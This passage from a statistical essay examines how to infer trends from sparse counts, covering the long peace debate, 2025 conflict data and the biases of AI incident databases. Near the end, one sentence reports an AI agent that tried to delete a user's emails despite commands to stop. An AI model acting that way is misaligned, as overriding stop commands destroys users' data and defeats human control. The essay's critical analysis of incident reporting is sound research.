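| Al-Sadr's ceasefire | He ends it or loses control of his militia |
| Separation of Sunnis and Shiites | Displaced people return, or a militia crosses the new boundaries |

The last surge brigade left in July 2008, and civilian deaths stayed at around 200 a month for the next three years. The extra troops were therefore not needed to keep violence low, although many other American soldiers remained.

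Al-Sadr's militia fought again in Basra and Baghdad in the spring of 2008, until he agreed to another ceasefire. His followers won 30 seats in the 2010 parliamentary election and joined the governing coalition. He then had something to lose by returning to war, unlike El Salvador's gang leaders when their tactical truce broke down.

The last American troops left in December 2011. Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaida in Iraq, took Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul that June. These losses fit both the warning that the Awakening was an uneasy truce with insurgents who had kept their weapons and the view that Iraqi forces could not hold the country alone. It is harder to blame the withdrawal alone because two and a half years passed before Mosul fell. In that time, civil war in Syria gave Islamic State a base across the border, and many Iraqi Sunnis grew angrier with their government.

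The later war is also weak evidence about why violence fell in 2007, because what ends a war may differ from what keeps the peace afterwards. The deals with Sunni fighters could have been the main cause of the fall even if Islamic State would still have invaded from Syria had every payment been made on time. The collapse of the deals could also have helped Islamic State in 2014 even if the deals had mattered little in 2007. The capture of Fallujah and Mosul does not test the argument about separation, which mainly concerned mixed neighbourhoods in Baghdad.

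## The absence of great-power war since 1945

The great powers last fought one another in the Second World War, unless China already counted as a great power when its troops fought the Americans in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Wars between great powers are so rare that even 80 years without one is weak evidence about the risk of another. By contrast, analysts of the fall in violence in Iraq had nearly 200,000 incident records to study.

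In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of almost every kind has declined. His main measures of war were the number of wars between great powers and war deaths per head of population. Great-power wars grew more destructive from 1500 to 1945 and then almost stopped. The historian John Lewis Gaddis had called the period after 1945 the *long peace*. *Apparent decline of war* reports a related estimate from around the time of Pinker's book, that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s.

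According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Pinker credited the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism with favouring empathy, self-control, morality and reason over predation, dominance, sadism and revenge.

### Quiet years and rare disasters

Imagine a world where war kills 10,000 people in an ordinary year, but every year has a 1% chance of a great war that kills 10 million. A typical century looks like this:

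| | Years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 99 | 990,000 |
| Year of the great war | 1 | 10,000,000 |

The average is about 110,000 deaths a year, and a single year accounts for 91% of the total. Someone who sees only 70 quiet years will calculate an average of 10,000, one eleventh of the true figure. The probability of 70 quiet years in a row is 49%.

If diplomacy halved the risk of great-power war from 1% to 0.5% a year, the probability of 70 quiet years would rise from about 50% to 70%. Those quiet years would be only 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 quiet years to rule out a risk of 1% a year.

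In the 1940s, Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the death tolls of wars follow a *power law*, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates α at 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about 30% of the wars above any given size are more than ten times that size. Of 100 wars that kill over 10,000 soldiers, about 30 kill over 100,000, nine kill over a million, and two or three kill over 10 million.

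### Two thousand years of conflict

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. The conflicts include mass killings by dictators such as Stalin and Mao.

Many of the death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore replaced each toll with a random value between its lowest and highest estimates and repeated the analysis. In another 100,000 trials, they randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts with over 25,000 deaths. The estimated tail hardly changed in either test.

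That tail is so heavy that, taken literally, the average death toll is infinite. However many conflicts a historian adds, a new record will eventually come along and push the average up again. But no war can kill more people than exist, so the real average must be finite. To estimate it, Cirillo and Taleb replaced each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the world population, 7.2 billion at the time. This barely changes the figure for an ordinary war, but it moves a war that kills everyone out to infinity, so the usual formulas for unbounded quantities apply. After fitting a curve, they converted the results back. They also scaled past death tolls up to today's population. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale, they estimated an average of 37 million deaths, about twice the 18 million in the recorded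 data. The exact figure depends on assumptions about wars deadlier than any on record, but the recorded average probably does understate the risk.

When deaths are not scaled for population, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, though individual gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. At a constant rate of one every 93 years, there would be a 52% chance of no such conflict in a 60-year period. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are evidence neither for nor against a change. They also write that humanity has been as violent as usual for 500 years, but their data don't support a claim that strong.

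Taleb's *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)* calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that follows a very large event. This is much like regression to the mean, since almost any period looks peaceful after the deadliest war on record.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, object that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data, so nobody can check the results. They add that a test on all 565 conflicts could easily miss a recent change. For example, if a coin is fair for 500 tosses and then has only a 30% chance of heads for the next 65, it would produce about 270 heads in total, including about 20 in the last 65 tosses. A test of whether the coin is fair would give a p-value of about 0.3 on all the tosses, but below 0.01 on the last 65 alone.

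### How long the peace would have to last

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested for a change after the Second World War, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Each war had between 1,000 and 16.6 million battle deaths. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large wars.

| Starting years | Large wars | Average interval |
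|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The Second World War belongs to the earlier period because it began in 1939. Ten of the 19 large wars in that period started between 1914 and 1939.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes. He kept the real starting years but gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the 95 real ones. A war in 1980 was therefore as likely to receive the Second World War's toll as a war in 1850. Sixty-two percent of the simulated histories included a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

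That 62% overstates how ordinary the long peace is, because it includes quiet periods at any point in the history, while Pinker's claim is about the years after 1945. The coin-toss test, weighted for the lengths of the two periods, gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is still far above the customary 0.05.

Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003 and assumed that real large wars would continue at one every 12.8 years. The difference between the real and simulated records would become statistically significant only after another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. If the risk has not changed, a war as deadly as the Second World War should happen about once every 161 years, and the chance of going 80 years without one is about 60%.

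Clauset infers that the risk of war cannot have changed dramatically since 1945. But Spagat and van Weezel point out that the same data would fit a world in which wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become almost impossible, because no war since 1945 has come close to that size. Clauset's result therefore does not limit how much the risk of another world war may have fallen.

He also suggests that the world total may hide opposite regional trends. European powers stopped fighting one another while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia.

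### The risk of escalation

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller began the research for *Only the Dead* (2019) hoping to show that war was declining. He tested how often states use force against one another, how deadly their wars become and whether the causes of war have weakened. *Bear F. Braumoeller's "Only the Dead"* (Zeringue, 2019) quotes his conclusion that the rate at which states use force has risen more than it has fallen over 200 years. He accepts that the rate fell after the Cold War but calls this an exception.

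Braumoeller also found no decline in the chance that a small war will grow into a huge one. He thinks wars become huge when leaders who don't want to lose make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives his estimate that, with 50 wars in the next century, there is a 13% chance of one whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. That is about one in 360 for each war. By Spagat and van Weezel's figures, the Second World War killed about 0.8% of the world's population in battle, so Braumoeller's estimate assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest war on record.

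### Deaths per head and absolute deaths

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1939 and 7.2 billion in 2015. A war that killed a given number of people would therefore have a death rate 68% lower in 2015 than in 1939. Dividing deaths by population produces a decline even if wars of every size remain as common as before.

Clauset objects that adjusting for world population assumes that each additional person adds equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight can also make a constant number of wars look like a decline. If the number of countries rises from 50 to 200, the number of pairs rises from 1,225 to 19,900, so the same number of wars would appear as a 94% fall in the rate per pair.

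Spagat and van Weezel defend deaths per head as the right measure of how likely a random person is to die in war. They included civil wars and compared 362 wars that began from 1816 to 1945 with 212 that began from 1946 to 2007. If the earlier proportion of very deadly wars still applied, the probability of having none in the later period would be:

| Deaths per 100,000 people, at least | Earlier wars that deadly | Probability of none in 212 later wars |
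|---|---|---|
| 781 (Second World War) | 1 | 0.56 |
| 499 (First World War) | 2 | 0.31 |
| 52 (American Civil War) | 3 | 0.17 |

None of these results is significant. Moving the dividing line to 1950 made many results significant, because it put the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier period. Choosing the date after seeing when the biggest wars happened makes a low p-value easier to get.

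Other researchers searched for the date statistically. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found that 1950 was the most likely turning point in battle deaths in wars between states, using death counts not adjusted for population. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1950 and 1994, but also around the 1830s and 1910. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the turning point could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

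These findings are compatible with Clauset's. Nygård and colleagues modelled wars of all sizes, so they could detect a change in typical wars even if the record contains too few very large wars to show whether those have become less likely. The number of deaths can also stay constant while each person's risk falls, as the population grows.

### Evidence about causes

In 2012 Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, answered an earlier essay by Taleb. He agreed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and denied ever having said that major wars were impossible. But he thought it unlikely that the long peace was "just a freakish streak of luck", for reasons that do not depend on the number of wars:

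- States had almost stopped conquering territory.
- Conscription, the length of military service and military spending as a share of the economy had fallen sharply.
- The known statistical predictors of military disputes had all declined.
- Developed countries no longer considered war against one another a real option.

Pinker rejected the idea that people had invented these observations afterwards to explain a lucky run, because scholars had made many of them more than three decades earlier.

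Evidence about causes can support a decline that the counts alone cannot establish. In the earlier example, 70 quiet years favoured the safer world by only 1.4 to 1. If independent evidence favoured it by 5 to 1, the combined odds would be 7 to 1. But some of Pinker's evidence isn't independent, since governments may cut their armies because they already expect peace. Trade, alliances and democracy are better candidates for independent evidence, and Clauset accepts there is substantial evidence that they reduce the risk of war. He told Nautilus that a model that included who fought, where and why might show a change in less than another 100 to 140 years.

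An argument from causes also has to be revised when the causes change. Clauset notes that alliances can break up, democracies can become autocracies and trade ties can weaken. Pinker's examples of wars that had become less likely included a Russian invasion of Europe. He probably wasn't thinking of Ukraine, but Russia's invasion in 2022 and its annexation of Ukrainian territory weaken his point about conquest.

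Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. If the yearly risk of a great war fell from 1% to 0.5%, but such a war killed 50 million people instead of 10 million, average deaths would rise from 100,000 to 250,000 a year.

### The record to 2025

In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2020) noted that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He suggested that Pinker might yet prove right. At Clauset's average of one new war every 1.91 years, the chance of no new war in a given 17-year period would be about 1 in 7,000. But Clauset's data also include an 18-year gap between wars, so wars probably cluster more than they would at a constant rate. The period without wars may have reflected a real fall in risk, but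 it has since ended.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives the latest figures from its conflict data programme, whose records begin in 1946:

| | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between states | 8 | 2 in 2023; highest on record |
| All conflicts involving a state | 65 | highest on record |
| Wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year | 13 | highest since 1992 |
| Deaths from one-sided violence against civilians | 76,500 | up more than 400% on 2024 |
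| Deaths in conflicts between non-state groups | 14,500 | lowest since 2013 |
| All deaths in organised violence | 244,600 | second-highest since 1994 |

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data, put the total for 2024 at 188,000, a rise of about 30%. World population grows by only about 1% a year, so deaths per head have also risen, to about 3 per 100,000 people.

The rise from two to eight conflicts between states is weaker evidence than it looks. Uppsala counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, so the eight include clashes far too small to appear in Clauset's data. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the rise. That test also assumes the conflicts are independent, but several of the eight belong to one regional conflict involving Israel and Iran.

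None of the conflicts PRIO lists was a direct war between great powers, so Pinker's narrowest claim still holds. But Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. One such war since 2003 is still consistent with Clauset's post-1945 average of one every 12.8 years.

The rise in total deaths came largely from Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. Worldwide, deaths from one-sided violence rose by at least 61,000, while total deaths rose by about 57,000. If the two years' figures are comparable, deaths from all other organised violence fell slightly. The total could fall sharply in a year without a massacre on that scale, even if the risk of another had not changed.

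## Public databases of AI incidents

People who count artificial intelligence (AI) incidents have no agreed rule for what to include, unlike Uppsala University's researchers, who apply a threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year to every conflict they count. AI incident databases get most of their information from the news. Their totals have risen steeply, but so have the use of AI and the attention it gets. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

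The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, relies on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Human editors then decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already listed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, rather than searching systematically.

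The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. The software processes four days of news at a time, so it can count a death in March and the resulting lawsuit in June as two incidents.

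The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository uses human curators and takes submissions from the public. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the repository's definition covers events that cause or could cause harm, provided they become public.

Duplicates can greatly exaggerate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

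The databases also differ greatly in size. In the spring of 2026, AIID had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases in September 2026 and removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

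The gap can be even wider for a single topic. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They had removed duplicates, so some incidents credited to one database may also appear in another. Even so, an analyst who switched databases between two years could report a large rise or fall when the number of incidents had not changed.

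Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. AIID's editors made one entry when Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two when delivery robots from two companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. A software fault that affects many people can therefore add less to the count than two minor accidents.

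### Six filters between a harm and the count

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from a harmful event to a database entry into six filters. Together these filters determine the recording rate.

An incident can pass *detection* only if the harm is noticeable. In the paper's hypothetical example, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so nobody may spot the pattern. *Attribution* requires someone to recognise that AI was involved. In May 2023 a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in which doctors used an AI-enabled navigation system. A stroke can look like an ordinary complication, and AIID's editors did not enter the case until mid-2026. The case against the system is still only an allegation.

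*Recording* requires someone to create a record that survives. If a user deletes a harmful conversation and the company keeps no copy, there is nothing left to report. *Disclosure* requires the record to reach someone who will report it, and companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. AIID began collecting official responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few from developers or the organisations using their systems.

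*Capture* requires the database to pick up a published report. Local journalists in Kosovo had covered fake political videos for months before an AIID editor searched for their stories. Finally, *scope* requires the event to fit the database's definition. In August 2025 a robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. AIID accepts such near misses as incidents, but the OECD defines them as hazards.

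Losses multiply across the six filters. If each lets through 70% of incidents, about 12% reach the database. If each lets through 65%, only 7.5% do, and the count falls by 36% even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The five-point drop at any one filter would attract little notice.

A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on English-language social media can pass all six filters within days, while slow or diffuse harm to people with little access to journalists or lawyers may never do so.

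### Yearly totals that keep growing

The most widely quoted AIID totals come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Past totals change as editors add older incidents, so each figure needs a date:

| Year of incident | AIID total | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 | AI Index, April 2025 |
| 2024 | 233 | AI Index, April 2025 |
| 2025 | 362 | AI Index, April 2026 |
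| 2025 | at least 399 | after entries added in May–July 2026 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total number of AI incidents at 362 in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The security firm RockCyber quotes the 2025 edition as reporting a 56.4% rise from 2023 to 2024, which implies a 2023 total of about 149.

That edition gives the same total for 2024 as the previous one did. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID keeps updating its data for past years, so the AI Index probably reused its earlier figure. If so, its comparison of the two years was fair, because it took each total a few months after the year ended. Comparing a new total for 2026 with an updated total for 2025 would be unfair and could show a fall that hadn't happened.

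The last row of the table comes from the incident dates in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026. Of the first 122, 41 are about events in those three months, 31 are about events earlier in 2026, 47 are about events in previous years, and three have no date. Of the 47 older events, 37 happened in 2025, which raises that year's total by about 10% if the AI Index counts incidents by when they happened.

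Atherton warns against treating the batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had led him to look more closely at local coverage and then search for earlier incidents. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that he groups under political influence. A reader who took the batch at face value might conclude that Kosovo had more AI propaganda than anywhere else.

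This one search also changes the overall trend. Editors added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and, judging by the entry numbers, 109 from February to April. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the rise from 109 to 148. Without the 15 Kosovo entries, the p-value is about 0.14, so chance could explain the remaining rise.

If Atherton goes back to his usual reading, the next batch may be smaller even if there are just as many incidents.

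### Correcting for late entries

Insurers and public-health agencies have long had to estimate totals from incomplete reports. The simplest correction is

**estimated total = entries so far ÷ share normally entered by this time**

Suppose editors enter half of all incidents within three months, and half of the remainder in each further three months. An analyst looks at the database six weeks after a quarter ends, when that quarter's incidents are on average three months old:

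| Quarter | Entries so far | Share entered | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| One before | 90 | 75% | 120 |
| Two before | 105 | 87.5% | 120 |

The raw entries suggest that incidents have fallen by 43% in six months, but the corrected totals have not changed at all.

The estimate for the latest quarter could range from roughly 100 to 140 through chance alone. An error in the assumed share of incidents already entered can change it more. The 60 entries imply 150 incidents if editors usually enter only 40% by this point, and 100 if they usually enter 60%.

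The correction also depends on the date of the count. On the last day of the quarter, its incidents are six weeks old on average, and with the same pattern of delays editors would have entered about 28% of them. Sixty entries would therefore imply about 215 incidents. Dividing by one half would give 120, nearly 100 too few.

The delay includes both the time between an incident and the first published report of it and the time from that report until an editor creates an entry. The chart of reporting lag on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page covers only the first part, so an analyst who used the chart alone would correct too little. For the fake videos in Kosovo, the second part was probably much longer than the first.

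The correction also assumes that delays haven't changed. If AIID gained editors and entered incidents sooner, the correction would make the latest total too high. It would make the total too low if volunteers lost interest and entered incidents later, which would falsely suggest an improvement. An analyst can check for such changes by saving a copy of the database every month and comparing how quickly each quarter's count grows.

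### A public-health model of AI incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to correct for late reports, growth in the use of AI, and changes in media attention. They borrowed their approach from disease surveillance, where officials have to act before they know how many people are ill.

Instead of estimating an exact rate, their model assigns each kind of incident to one of six phases:

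1. No known incidents, which may only mean that nobody has detected any.
2. Rare incidents.
3. Rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use of the technology.
4. A persistently high rate that safeguards have not reduced.
5. Continuing incidents, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm because safeguards work.
6. Rare incidents that safeguards keep under control.

The phases are meant to guide policy. Rapid expansion might justify compulsory reporting, for example, while rare incidents might call only for closer monitoring.

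The model first reconstructs when incidents happened from the dates of the reports. It then divides the number of incidents by a *proxy* for exposure, meaning how much people used the technology. For self-driving cars, the researchers used the autonomous miles that companies report to California. Nobody knows how many deepfakes (faked images, videos and voices) people make, so for these the researchers used the number of stars that programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub. A star's weight halves every 24 months, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000.

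For deepfakes, the model also takes account of how often people search for the word on Google. In simplified form,

log(expected incidents) = a + log(exposure) + b × search interest

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If searches double and recorded incidents rise only as much as they usually do when searches double, the model treats the rise as media attention and not as extra danger.

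This adjustment can remove part of a real increase along with the effect of publicity, because a wave of deepfake fraud would itself make people search for deepfakes. GitHub stars are also a weak measure of exposure, because a criminal can use a program thousands of times without giving it a star.

The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because companies testing them in California must report collisions, and those reports can be used to check news coverage. AIID had 75 incidents over 128 months, with none in 57% of those months. The average reporting delay was 170 days. The researchers fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that an unobserved state, such as normal or elevated risk, produces each month's figures. They chose six states to match their six phases rather than deriving the number from the data, which left an average of 12 or 13 incidents per state.

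The researchers concluded that this model, and others like it, could not determine the level of risk from the incident data. For self-driving cars, the results alternated between calm periods and spikes. For deepfakes, a different method, which looks for lasting breaks in a series, found a permanent shift to a new level. In both cases, they thought the calculations could help a panel of experts choose a phase but could not replace the panel.

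Expert judgements can mislead the public too. Atherton wrote on the AIID blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". The source was a blog post about a collection of news stories. Articles like the Guardian's can also prompt readers to submit more incidents.

### Have some harms become rarer?

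Some breakdowns of AI Incident Database (AIID) data show fewer incidents of misinformation and discrimination in 2025 than in 2024, although the total number of incidents rose. Such a decline could result from fewer harms, less press interest, or changes in how people collect and sort the reports.

Independent evidence gives little support for a large fall in misinformation. In a new accuracy test described by Stanford HAI, 26 leading models hallucinated, or made up false information, at rates between 22% and 94%. The test does not show whether those rates were higher a year earlier, but the models could clearly still mislead people. HAI also says that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness over time.

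Loss of news value is a more plausible explanation for the fall in misinformation incidents. A chatbot inventing a fact was news in 2023, but by 2025 most readers had seen it happen. False statements still reach the database when they leave an official record, as when a judge punishes a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case. In AIID's mid-2026 batch, 19 entries concern errors in court filings, journalism and other formal documents. A wrong answer to a student's history question usually leaves no such record.

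Late entries also affect both categories. That batch added seven cases of political influence from 2025, after that year's totals had appeared. Discrimination cases often depend on lawsuits, which take years, and the batch also includes alleged wrongful arrests from 2021 and 2024 that involved facial recognition.

Changes in how incidents are classified can also make a count fall. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify AIID reports, which it says are inevitably a somewhat biased sample because reporting is voluntary. Its scheme has separate headings for damage to the information ecosystem and for political manipulation, and a fake election video could plausibly go under either. If the classifier starts putting such videos under political manipulation instead, misinformation appears to fall. Adding the counts under both headings would reveal the shift, just as adding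 burglaries to unlawful entries can reveal that police have downgraded burglaries.

The decline in reported misinformation incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI has become more truthful, and the decline in reported discrimination incidents doesn't settle whether AI has become less discriminatory. A better test would compare counts taken equally long after each year ended, use the same classifier for both years, and check the results against court filings and complaints to regulators.

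Some breakdowns also show a smaller share of incidents blamed on weak capability, where an AI system did its job badly. A share can fall while the number of incidents rises. Suppose weak capability caused 30% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 22% of the 362 in 2025. The share would have dropped by more than a quarter, but the number would have risen from about 70 to about 80. With these totals, the number would fall only if the share dropped by more than about 36%.

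Changes in how incidents are collected can also shrink the share of entries that concern weak capability. If 40 of 133 entries do, the share is 30%. Adding 15 fake political videos from Kosovo, which are deliberate misuse, reduces it to 27%. Ordinary mistakes may also have become less newsworthy than fraud and sexual deepfakes.

Some of the decline could still reflect real improvement, since AI systems have become more accurate at many tasks. But people also give them harder and riskier work, so better systems can cause as many failures as before. A falling share doesn't show which of these changes was larger.

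### Dividing incidents by usage

The strongest statistical case that AI has become safer compares incidents with usage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an incident index and a usage index, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines business spending with the numbers of users, messages and *tokens* (the pieces of text that models process).

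By 2025, incidents had risen to 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of usage had dropped by about 80%.

The researchers then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each data series and each pair of series in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception excluded both AIID and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remained. In that version the ratio rose sharply, partly because much of the data for 2023 was missing.

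This check shows that no single series produced the result, but it can't remove a bias common to AIID and the lawsuits. Both depend on someone outside the company noticing a harm and thinking it worth pursuing. If the fraction of harms that outsiders notice and pursue fell from 10% to 2%, that alone would account for the whole 80% drop.

Such a fall is possible because the number of people who record incidents has not grown as fast as AI usage. Usage grew about 350% a year, so AIID's volunteers and editors would have had to process more than four times as many incidents each year to keep recording the same share, but they added 108 entries in one three-month period and 109 in the next. If editors' time limits the count, it will fall relative to usage however dangerous AI is. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra attention AI receives.

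Their comparison of figures from a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's actions and reports on harmful content grew 5.1 times while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. At that pace, the rate would fall by 23% in two years, not 80%. These figures have the opposite bias, because a company that invests in better detection finds more violations. They also include attempts that the company stopped before anyone was harmed.

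The measure of usage is also flawed. Newer models use many more tokens per answer, so token counts can multiply while the number of answers stays the same. Business spending grew 25-fold, but most recorded incidents involve consumers.

Usage has probably grown faster than recorded incidents. But the data do not show that AI has become 80% safer per use, and Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, citing a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer could therefore face larger losses even if incidents became rarer per use.

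A narrower question allows a better comparison. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID entries that match | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about self-harm or suicide | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

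The number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds, but the risk per conversation nearly halved. The researchers classify this as *mitigating*, meaning that exposure is growing while harm per use declines. After accounting for uncertainty, they give that classification a weight of 59%.

News coverage doesn't affect the estimate of harmful responses, which is a big advantage over incident counts. But the estimate relies almost entirely on figures from OpenAI. The company said that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models responded badly in tests, from which the researchers estimated that the rate of bad responses was 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. They applied these rates to every chatbot.

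OpenAI used deliberately challenging conversations for those tests, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The fall in the share is more reliable, provided the tests stayed the same and other companies improved as much. Similar figures from Google or Character.AI, whose chatbots are popular with teenagers, would help check this.

The method works less well for crime. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because nobody has a usable measure of exposure to them. Attackers don't say how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported.

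### Forecasts of the totals

Forecasts of the yearly AIID total are scarce. Abraham and colleagues instead designed their model to give the probability that a kind of incident moves from one phase to another. In their made-up example, a rare kind of incident has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly.

The annual total grew by 56% from 2023 to 2024 and by 55% from 2024 to 2025. As a simple benchmark, another 55% rise would bring the total for 2026 to about 560 incidents, as counted in spring 2027. Editors added 257 entries from February to July 2026, a pace of about 510 a year, but many of those entries concern incidents from earlier years.

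Any such forecast is partly a prediction of how many volunteers AIID will have and what they will look for. New laws may not change this much, because the European Union and California require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but don't require the authorities to publish the reports. A total of 400 for 2026 would fall well short of the projection, but it could result from tired volunteers adding fewer incidents as easily as from safer AI. Anyone who makes a forecast should specify when the count will be taken and whether incidents are counted by the day they happened or the day an editor entered them.

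### What the databases can show

One well-documented entry can show that a failure is possible. For example, a company planning to let an AI agent manage email can find a case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a user's messages despite commands to stop. The company can then test its own system for the same fault without knowing how common it is.

The totals can serve as a minimum count once analysts have removed duplicates and reports that don't describe actual harm. They are much less useful for estimating how many incidents are missing. Researchers used the overlap between two registers to estimate unrecorded injuries in Sweden, but AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news stories. An event that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both, so the method would underestimate the number of missing incidents.

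The reports attached to each incident also show what happened afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* used all 962 incidents then in AIID, with their 4,743 reports, to study how companies, officials and others responded. News coverage is better suited to studying responses than to measuring risk, because journalists largely record public reactions.

To estimate rates, analysts need sources that do not depend on the news, such as user surveys, company logs, or compulsory reports like those on automated vehicle crashes. Incident databases can help them decide what to ask. For example, AIID listed two cases in which scammers used AI-generated pictures of lost pets to demand money for vet bills. Before that, a survey of fraud victims would probably not have included questions about such pictures.

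## Crash reports of automated vehicles

AI incident databases rely mostly on the press, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes did not.

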